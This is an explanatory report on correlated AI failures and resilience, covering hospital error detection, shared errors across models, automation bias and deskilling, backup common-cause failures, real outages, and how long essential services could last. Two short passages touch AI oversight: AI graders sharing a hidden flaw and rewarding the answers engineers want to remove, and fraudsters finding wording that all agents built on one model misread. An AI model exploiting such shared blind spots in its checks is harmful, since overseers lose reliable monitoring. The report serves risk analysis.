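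A small rise in errors is hard to detect even with such checks. Suppose the million daily cases come from 5,000 hospitals with 200 each, and the error rate rises from 5% to 5.5%. A hospital would have to check about 7,600 cases to distinguish the rise from chance (by two standard errors). At ten checks a day, that would take 760 days. Even checking all 200 of its daily cases, it would need 38 days, so the 30 days in the example are not especially pessimistic. If 100 hospitals pooled their ten daily checks, they would need eight days, and all 5,000 together would need only hours.

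Checking one tool's answer against another's can be worthless if both use the same model. Suppose a hospital's tool is wrong in 5% of cases and a second, independent tool has the same error rate. The second will be right in about 95% of the cases the first gets wrong. If they share a model instead, the second will mostly repeat the first one's answers, and the doctor may take the agreement as confirmation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) similarly argues that adding more AI agents provides little redundancy if they all fail on the same inputs.

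### People whom every system fails

Models from different companies should make better second opinions, but they also make many of the same mistakes. Much of the recent work measuring this follows a Stanford-led study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. In it, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined how often a person gets a wrong result from every available system, which they call a systemic failure. For example, if one voice assistant can't understand a user, she can buy another, but that won't help if none of them can understand her.

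The study used an existing audit of commercial AI services from 2020 to 2022. The audit covered eleven datasets and three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative. Each task was tested on systems from three companies, drawn from a group that included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) gives the audit's size as 1.7 million data points.

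For each dataset, Toups and colleagues compared the observed share of systemic failures with the share expected if the systems failed independently. That expected share is the product of the three error rates. The table shows this calculation for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
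| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| YELP (text) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

The observed share was higher in all eleven datasets. It was often about half the error rate of the most accurate system, which means that when that system was wrong, both of the others were also wrong about half the time.

Improving individual models did little to reduce systemic failures. When Amazon's text system improved on the WAIMAI dataset between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 78 systemic failures but created 78 new ones. Across all the improvements in the study, only about 10% of the gains came on cases that both other systems got wrong, though these cases made up 27% of the errors that could have been fixed.

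People's errors are not fully independent either. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists were right or wrong together even more often, compared with chance, than two AI models were. But the models failed together most often on the darkest skin, while the dermatologists showed no such pattern. Toups and colleagues also looked at some of the faces that every system had misread and labelled them easily. If consulted, a person can therefore catch errors that a second or third model would miss.

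### What later studies have added

The 2023 study counted cases in which every system was wrong, even if their answers differed. But a fault is easier to notice when the wrong answers differ, because a user who sees two different answers knows that something is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often wrong answers to multiple-choice questions match. Among 71 language models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%.

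More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who paid for both could get almost nothing from the second. Using one model to grade another has a similar weakness, because the grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it makes the same mistake.

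Other studies have also found that different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user would have had no way to tell which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models can be highly confident in wrong answers they share, although it compared them on only 46 questions.

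Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute what such numbers show. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. Now suppose both models always get the easier half of the questions right, and each gets 60% of the harder half right. Both are then wrong on 8% of all questions (half of 40% × 40%), even though neither influences the other and they share no special flaw. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty in this way, most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations turned slightly negative.

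The study doesn't conclude that the models are independent, because the only evidence that a question is hard may be that many models get it wrong. An analysis of OpenAI's models alone found hardly any correlation, though these models are probably closely related. More of the correlation appeared when other companies' models were added to the comparison. The measurement is therefore least reliable when all the models are alike.

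A hospital that wants a second opinion needs to know how often the second model will be wrong when the first one is. It will often be wrong whether the cause is shared training data or a hard case, so the hospital doesn't need to settle this dispute.

The cause matters more for a new fault. All these studies measure errors that models have had since their release. An update that damages one company's model doesn't reach a rival's, so a hospital that sent a sample of cases to both would see them start to disagree more often. Comparing the updated model with last month's version would work nearly as well. Comparing models can therefore detect a sudden fault fairly well, but it is a poor way to detect a flaw they all picked up in training. Reliably exposing that kind of flaw requires a source that doesn't depend on a model, such as a biopsy.

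### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

In most hospitals, the doctor who reads the model's answer is supposed to be the independent source. Doctors are subject to automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. In aviation and monitoring work, people with this bias act on a machine's bad advice and overlook problems it fails to flag.

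*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The paper also describes an experiment in which wrong advice did as much damage when doctors believed it came from a person, so part of the problem is deference to advice in general.

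A model's own errors may differ from errors that researchers plant. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of an AI tool for lung pathology in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of the 120, and in 93 they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. In 81 of those 93 they had already been wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 they switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. The pathologists mostly missed the AI's errors because they found the same cases hard, and less often because they deferred to it.

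*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found fairly modest deference to AI. Pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger.

Attempts to protect clinicians from bad AI advice have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested hiding predictions that were likely to be wrong, in a study of 259 clinicians. This reduced the harm from bad advice, but the clinicians became more likely to leave patients untreated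 who needed treatment, perhaps because they took the absence of a prediction as reassurance. A faulty model that stops raising alarms could mislead clinicians in the same way.

The lung trial suggests how a fault in a shared model might look to doctors at a single hospital. In the example, the fault causes one extra error a day at each of the 5,000 hospitals. If doctors catch about a fifth of these, each hospital would find one every five days, in addition to the roughly two ordinary errors it already catches each day. Doctors across the country would catch a thousand extra errors a day, but hardly any of the doctors would suspect a common cause.

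### Where reports of AI errors go

Someone therefore has to collect the reports. In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, expanded its reporting network to let healthcare providers report AI-related risks, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). The US Food and Drug Administration has long collected reports about faulty medical devices, but a general-purpose model that summarises letters may not count as a device.

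A network like ECRI's could detect a fault much sooner, as the pooling example shows, if its reports included the model involved. But hospitals often know only the name of the product. If five products run on one model, their errors may look like five unrelated problems unless suppliers have to disclose the model and its version. The network also can't count errors that nobody catches. Regular checks of randomly chosen cases would be better at finding these, because they don't rely on a doctor becoming suspicious.

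Toups and colleagues note that no single company or hospital is responsible for failures that span all of them, so none has much reason to look for such failures. They suggest that governments may need to monitor these failures and create incentives to reduce them.

### The Polish study of lost skill

Once a hospital has noticed the fault and switched the model off, its staff have to work without it, and they may have become worse at doing so. The best-known evidence for this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one.

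Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The date of the examination then determined whether the system was on. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

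The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors would therefore find growths in about 60 fewer patients per thousand. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so the drop may have been mainly in less dangerous growths.

The study's before-and-after comparison wasn't randomised, and other things changed between the two periods. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so tiredness might explain the drop. But the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than those figures suggest, because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to see more patients from the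 waiting list. The suspension may also have changed which patients came, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season could have played a part.

The detection rates also fit a change in patients. The rate was 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Afterwards, it was 25.3% in examinations with the AI switched on and 22.4% in those without it. If the AI helps at all, something else probably lowered both later rates, although the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance.

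Osmani also doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. He thought the doctors might only have changed their habits. The effect on a patient examined on the day the AI fails is the same either way, but a doctor can probably correct a habit faster than relearn a skill.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, prefer the term "skill reallocation": when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they would need without the tool, and they recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

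### The Norwegian trial and other follow-ups

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

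| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the results make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, but a smaller loss is still possible.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the first days after a model fails would be the worst, when stocks of drugs and staff goodwill are also highest. Or the experienced Norwegians may have lost nothing because they had never relied on the AI, which did not raise their detection rate while they had it.

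Smaller studies are also fairly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues, whose work Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six Polish endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies.

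All the doctors in these studies still held the instrument, searched the bowel and decided what to remove, while the AI only added marks on a screen. The studies therefore provide little evidence of how well a pharmacist could plan an order after a model had done it for five years.

### Whether practice keeps a skill alive

Airlines have had this problem for decades. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

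Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their handling of the aircraft was mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. This is a bad sign for work with AI models, because the models mostly take over judgement.

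The Polish study also gives reason to doubt that practice is enough. After the AI arrived, the doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, far more than any hospital would schedule as a drill. If the AI really caused the drop in detection, that much practice didn't prevent it. Perhaps people need to practise with full attention and learn how well they did, as pilots do when a simulator scores them. An endoscopist who misses a growth usually never finds out.

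Hospital downtime drills usually prepare staff only for a few hours without the records system. Nurses and doctors learn where the paper forms are and practise using them and the phone. That would help a great deal in an outage like the CrowdStrike failure, but it can't teach a new pharmacist how much of a drug to order. To test whether staff can do that, a hospital would have to ask them to plan a week's orders without the model and then compare those orders with what the wards used.

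### How long people remain a credible fallback

People can probably take over from the model as long as they still do the whole task and it only makes suggestions, though they may miss more than they used to, particularly in the first weeks without it. If people only approve the model's answers, the pilots' results suggest that their judgement will fade before their routine skills do. Nobody has measured how quickly this happens with AI models, but it would be reasonable to start worrying after a year or two without practice.

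A shortage of staff may become a problem before a loss of skill does. Suppose a hospital gives a model work that used to occupy 100 people and keeps 40 of them to supervise it. Each year 10% of the staff leave, and their replacements never learn to do the work by hand. Those who did learn can still work by hand at 80% of their old speed.

| Years since the change | Staff who know the manual work | Share of the old workload they could cover |
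|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 26% |
| 5 | 59% | 19% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% |

Most of the capacity disappears on the first day, when 60 people leave. If a fifth of the work is urgent and the rest can wait, the remaining staff are a credible fallback for four to five years. Teaching every new recruit to do the work by hand would keep the share of the work that staff could cover near 32%, but training each recruit would take some months. If the hospital had kept only 20 people instead of 40, they could have covered at most 16% of the work, which would have been too little from the start.

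## Whether repair tools and backups would fail with the model

If a hospital's remaining staff can do only a third of the work, the other two-thirds must go to another fallback, such as a second model or older software, or wait until engineers repair the model. But whatever broke the model might also break the fallback or the engineers' repair tools.

### How a shared cause weakens a backup

A backup protects only against failures that it does not share. To estimate how much protection that leaves, engineers often use the beta-factor model, developed for nuclear plants in the 1970s. Suppose a main system and its backup each fail with probability p on a given day. A share β of each one's failures has a common cause that disables both, and the rest happen separately. The chance that both fail on the same day is then about

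βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both fail separately on the same day. The table uses an assumed p of 0.01.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both fail on a given day | Average time between joint failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.0001 | 27 years |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 14 years |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 2.5 years |
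| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 200 days |
| 1 (the backup always fails too) | 0.01 | 100 days |

With a β of 0.1, a joint failure is eleven times as likely as it would be if the systems were independent. Adding a third system with the same common cause would only lower the chance from 0.00108 to 0.00100, while halving β would cut it by almost half.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Their safeguards are techniques for making AI safe, but the same arithmetic applies to backups. Even with a β of only 0.1, meaning that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause shared by all ten, they would all fail together about 1% of the time.

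Nobody has a good estimate of β for AI models, and an average could be misleading because it counts short and long failures equally. Suppose a hospital's main model fails 100 times in a decade. Ninety-nine of the failures are short login faults that don't affect its backup model, and one is a month-long failure at a data centre that both models use. β is only 1%, but the backup is useless during the long failure, when the hospital needs it most, and the login faults would give no warning of this.

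### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

A backup can share faults with the main system even if different people wrote it. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). At the time, some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the answer most of the versions gave.

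Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked independently, using the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs made no errors, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same error rates would have produced only about 130 such inputs. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed.

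The published counts also give a rough estimate of 2% for β, since the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs and the average pair failed together on about 13. Adding a second program as a backup would have made failures about 54 times rarer, compared with about 1,900 times if the programs had failed independently. The backup was therefore well worth having, but much less reliable than a calculation that assumed independence would suggest.

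Several students got the same inputs wrong because those inputs were hard, not because the students had copied one another, and their mistakes sometimes differed. Jo and colleagues raise the same issue about AI models that fail on the same difficult questions. Critics objected that professional teams following a stricter process would share fewer errors, and a hospital shouldn't rely on a β of 2% for a small student program.

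Agents built on one AI model have much more in common than those students did. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 analysis from Australia's Gradient Institute, calls the resulting danger "monoculture collapse". It describes a hypothetical case in which five agents, all variants of one model, look for fraud, each with its own job, such as scoring risk or checking compliance. When fraudsters find wording that the model misreads, all five miss the fraud, and their agreement makes the transactions look safe until human auditors spot the pattern.

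Keeping the agents from talking to one another wouldn't help, because the flaw is in the model they share. The shared flaw could also affect repairs, since five agents investigating a fault in their own model might all reach the same wrong diagnosis.

### Facebook's outage in October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline because of a fault in Facebook's backbone, the fibre-optic network that links its data centres (Facebook, 2021). During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to check the network's capacity, but it disconnected the whole network. A program that audits such commands should have blocked it, but a bug prevented this, according to Engadget's *Facebook explains how its October 4th outage started*.

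A safety feature then made the outage worse by disconnecting Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. The servers were still running, but engineers had designed each one to withdraw from the internet if it couldn't reach the data centres, since that usually meant its own connection was faulty. When the backbone went down, all of them withdrew, and nobody's computer could find Facebook.

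Repairs also depended on the systems that had failed. Engineers couldn't reach the data centres remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down, and many of the tools they would have used to investigate needed the DNS servers.

Facebook sent people to the data centres to restart the equipment by hand. This took time because Facebook had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to alter, even in person. Once the backbone was working, engineers restored services gradually, since a sudden rush of traffic could have crashed them again. Earlier drills in which the company took whole data centres offline helped with this last step, but no drill had simulated losing the entire backbone. The outage lasted more than seven hours, according to ThousandEyes.

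Facebook judged that better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. AI companies face a similar choice with model weights. Strict controls make the weights harder to steal, but they could also delay engineers who need to load a clean copy quickly.

### Rogers's outage in July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest phone and internet companies, took much longer to recover. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecoms regulator, dates the outage from 4:58 a.m. on 8 July 2022 to 7 a.m. the next day, or 26 hours. More than 12 million customers lost service, including institutions that handled electronic payments.

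Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade to its core network. Staff removed a filter that had limited how much routing information reached the core routers, and the flood of data crashed them. Rogers had originally rated the upgrade as high risk, but its scoring method lowered the rating for earlier successes, and by the sixth phase it was low.

Rogers used the same core network for mobile calls, home internet and its own internal traffic, according to iPhone in Canada's *CRTC Report Explains the ‘Catastrophic’ Rogers Outage from 2022* (2024). Engineers also needed that network to reach its controls, so when it failed in 2022, those working remotely couldn't log in. Many couldn't phone their colleagues either, because they relied on Rogers for both mobile service and home internet. The company had to send out SIM cards from rival carriers so that its staff could talk to one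 another.

Engineers struggled to find the cause without the routers' error logs. It took them about 14 hours, according to press accounts. Rogers then disconnected the faulty equipment, redirected traffic and restored services gradually. It has since carried out all the report's recommendations, according to BIV, a Vancouver business news outlet.

Both companies recovered because people who understood the equipment could travel to it. Rogers could also use a competitor's network. An AI company might likewise use a competitor's model to help repair its own, unless customers switching from the failed model had overloaded the competitor's.

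### How much repair work relies on AI

Companies had begun using AI to investigate outages by 2024. Meta, which owns Facebook, described one such tool in *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024). The tool narrows thousands of recent code changes to a few hundred, then uses a language model to pick the five most likely causes. In tests on past investigations, the true cause was among the five 42% of the time. In *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), Microsoft researchers reported up to 77% accuracy at classifying the causes of cloud incidents. Microsoft and Amazon have since offered customers agents that begin investigating as soon as an alarm goes off.

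Those accuracy figures are old, and newer models probably do better. A more accurate tool helps more in ordinary outages, but it also gives engineers less practice at finding faults themselves.

AI also writes much of the software engineers have to repair. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. The share has almost certainly risen since. People can still read and change this code, but an engineer who approved it in five minutes a year ago may need hours to understand it during an emergency.

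A circular dependency can slow a repair without blocking it. Suppose a serious fault takes 200 hours of engineers' time to fix by hand, or 40 with the model's help. The company used to have 50 engineers on call and now has ten. If the work divides evenly, ten engineers can fix the fault in 4 hours with the model and 20 hours without it. The outage would last five times as long without the model, but it would still be shorter than the Rogers outage.

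The repair is blocked only if people can't do some essential step. For example, an AI agent might have to approve every login to the servers, or nobody left at the company might understand the software that loads the weights. More staff and overtime wouldn't solve either problem quickly.

The provider's customers would also lose the tools they use for their own repairs. Suppose a water company has a software fault every ten hours and normally fixes each one in four hours with the model. If each repair takes 20 hours without it, then after 100 hours the company has had ten faults and fixed only five. The backlog would keep growing, even though the model's failure caused none of the faults. If thousands of companies had the same problem, they would all be looking for extra engineers at once.

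### Whether AI companies could repair a model without using it

An AI company could probably fix most faults with a rollback. If its engineers still wanted a model's help, they could run a private copy on servers that customers don't use. Anthropic quickly deployed a fix during the outage of 23 November 2026, but its status updates don't show whether Claude helped.

Silent errors are harder to deal with, as Anthropic found in August 2025 and described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). On 5 August, a routing fault began sending about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16%. Two other bugs appeared in late August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

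Anthropic fixed the routing logic on 4 September, a month after the fault began. Its tests had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen bad answers, and the three bugs produced a confusing mixture of symptoms. Claude was available almost all the time during this period, so the delay wasn't caused by losing the model, though losing it would have removed one source of help.

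A flaw from training could also affect the retraining meant to fix it. Dung and Mai describe a common training method in which one AI model grades another's answers, and the two can start from the same model. If that model has a hidden flaw, the grader may have it too and reward the answers that engineers are trying to eliminate. The company would then need people, an unaffected older model or a competitor's model to do the grading. Any of these could work, but retraining would probably take weeks or longer.

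No AI company seems to have published a test of how well it can repair its models without AI. A company could usefully test this by simulating a serious fault, switching off every AI tool for a day and seeing which repair steps its engineers can't complete.

### The US outages of November 2026

In November 2026, several important American computer systems failed within a week, and attempts to make them safer may have caused some of the failures.

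| Date | What failed | Explanation from the organisation or officials |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's Outlook, Teams and other services | A new update clashed with one from four months earlier as network traffic shifted |
| 13 November | Air traffic communications, which halted departures nationwide for more than four hours | A newly installed router malfunctioned, and excess traffic affected an old network |
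| 16 November | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase, including some with other banks | A software bug |
| Reported 17 November | An internal classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Planned maintenance |

*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the NSA and bank outages to botched security patches. AI models had found so many flaws in existing software that organisations were rushing to install fixes before attackers could use the same flaws. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same. According to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026), a congressional official told the paper that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. These accounts may not be independent, because Warner is vice-chair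 of the Senate Intelligence Committee and his office may have relied on the same briefings.

There is good evidence that companies were rushing to patch their software. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. It also quotes a security executive who says that emergency patches often go into essential systems within hours, without full testing. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, on top of 3,000 of its own staff. The reporter Dustin Volz explains in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) that companies used to save risky updates for weekend nights, when fewer people were online, but many now install them midweek.

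More patches can cause more outages even if each one is as safe as before. If each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installs 60 a month has about a 6% chance of an outage that month. With 1,200 patches the chance is 70%, or 91% if hurried testing doubles the risk of each patch.

It is much less certain that patches caused these particular failures. JPMorgan's fault came from a failed mainframe software update, which the bank withdrew, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in eju.tv's *Los bancos se apresuran a blindarse por temor a una oleada* (2026). That makes the patch explanation more plausible, but an update isn't necessarily a security patch. Radar Online's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026) notes that JPMorgan's public statement mentioned only a software bug. The head of the US bank regulator called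 it "an isolated incident", though his agency planned to investigate more closely.

On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent banking glitches on AI-driven security patching, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). But *A Week of Failures Exposes America's Digital Fragility* (Daitzman) reports that on the day of the JPMorgan failure, Bank of America said its own systems were running normally. Its customers may have had trouble only because their payments involved JPMorgan.

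The NSA's explanation comes from the Russian report *Банковские руководители и АНБ представили в Конгрессе объяснение массовых сбоев* (2026). The explanation doesn't necessarily contradict Warner's office, since installing patches is a form of maintenance.

Microsoft's president ruled out both AI and a cyberattack as causes of its outage. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI was finding bugs so quickly that the company had to deploy fixes almost at once, but he attributed the outage to a "latent bug" and a "perfect storm" of events. The air traffic failure has the weakest connection to AI patches. On 18 November, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress there was no indication so far that the outages were related. John Herrman of New York magazine thought the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence" (quoted in Mathis, 2026, *Are AI-driven outages the new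 normal?*).

Even if Warner's office is right, no AI model had failed. The models had found real flaws, which had prompted many organisations to make hurried changes at the same time. Such changes can also raise β. A bank that updates its main system and its backup on the same night may install the same faulty patch on both. Updating the backup two days later would protect it from faults that appear quickly, like the one in the CrowdStrike update, but would leave it open to attack for two more days. The delay would often be harmless, because attackers were known to have used 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, but nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use.

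The failure of a widely used model could prompt a similar rush, with thousands of organisations adapting their software to a different model within a day or two. They would have little time to test the changes, and many would lack enough skilled staff to make them. Bill Woodcock, who heads the internet infrastructure organisation Packet Clearing House, warned in the Bloomberg report that the loss of experienced mid-level technology staff had already left many companies vulnerable to small failures that spread.

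## Whether essential services could outlast the repair

Even a slow repair does limited harm if people can stay alive and healthy while they wait for it. A simultaneous failure becomes deadly on a large scale when a service people need to live, such as water, food, heating or medical care, runs out of stocks and workarounds before the repair is finished. It must also happen in so many places at once that the unaffected ones can't send enough help. Any one place is in danger if

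buffer time < repair time, and buffer time < time until help arrives

A town with ten days' supply of chlorine for its drinking water can get through a 30-day repair if a truck from another region arrives by the tenth day. The truck would probably arrive in time after a local failure, but after a worldwide one, the other region might need the chlorine itself, or the freight company might also be waiting for the same model to be repaired.

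### How long the stocks last

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, expects them to plan for 96 hours without outside support, though it doesn't require them to store enough fuel for that long. A German standard calls for 24 hours of emergency power. German law requires pharmacies to stock enough medicine to meet average demand for one week, and wholesalers to stock enough for two weeks.

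For other services, the best-known estimates come from *When Trucks Stop, America Stops* (American Trucking Associations, 2006). The report estimated that without trucks, US petrol stations would run out of fuel in a day or two, shops would run short of food in about three days, and water plants would run out of purification chemicals in two to four weeks. The group lobbies for the trucking industry, so it had a reason to make trucks look indispensable.

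Bulk stocks are much larger. Oil-importing members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil reserves equal to 90 days of net imports, and the world's grain stocks usually equal about 30% of a year's use, or three and a half months' supply.

| Service | Buffer time | Outlasts a 6-hour repair? | A 10-day repair? | A 3-month repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital generators | 1 to 4 days | Yes | No | No |
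| Water treatment chemicals | 2 to 4 weeks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Petrol stations | 1 to 2 days | Yes | No | No |
| National oil reserves | About 90 days | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Medicines in pharmacies | 1 week | Yes | No | No |
| Medicines at wholesalers | 2 weeks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Food in shops | About 3 days | Yes | No | No |
| Grain stocks | About 3½ months | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary AI outage ends within hours, far too soon to exhaust any of these supplies. In a ten-day failure, the world would still have plenty of oil and grain, but they would be in the wrong places. Moving them to shops and petrol stations takes ordering, scheduling and route planning, which a company might hand to an AI model.

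The table assumes that deliveries stop completely. A failed model doesn't damage trucks or roads, so some deliveries would continue, arranged by phone and on paper. If a shop normally holds *S* days' stock, people can get by on a share *n* of what they usually buy, and improvised deliveries bring in a share *m*, the stock lasts

*S* / (*n* − *m*) days

or indefinitely if *m* is at least as large as *n*. Take a shop with three days' stock whose customers can manage on 60% of their usual food. With no deliveries, the stock lasts five days. With 40% of normal deliveries it lasts 15 days, with 50% it lasts 30, and with 60% it never runs out. Raising deliveries from 40% to 50% is worth as much as doubling the stock. It may also be cheaper, since it mostly requires people who know whom to phone.

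The formula overestimates how long some services could last. A diabetic can't manage on 60% of the usual insulin. Frightened shoppers may also buy three weeks' food in an afternoon, which would empty the shelves regardless of how much was being delivered.

### How failures spread between networks

A failure in one service can also drain the buffers of others that depend on it. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) worked out mathematically how failures can spread between two networks that depend on each other. *Nature* published the paper in 2010, and much of the later research on such failures builds on it.

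In the model, networks A and B have the same number of nodes, with random links inside each network. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network. Failures then spread in rounds.

1. Some nodes in A fail, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. The gaps cut other nodes in A off from A's main cluster, so these fail too, along with their partners.
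3. The new gaps in B cut more nodes off from B's main cluster, and their partners in A fail.
4. The damage passes back and forth until a round causes no new failures.

If each node has *k* links on average and a share *p* of the nodes survives the initial failure, the share still working at the end is

*p*(1 − *f*)², where *f* = exp(−*kp*(1 − *f*)²)

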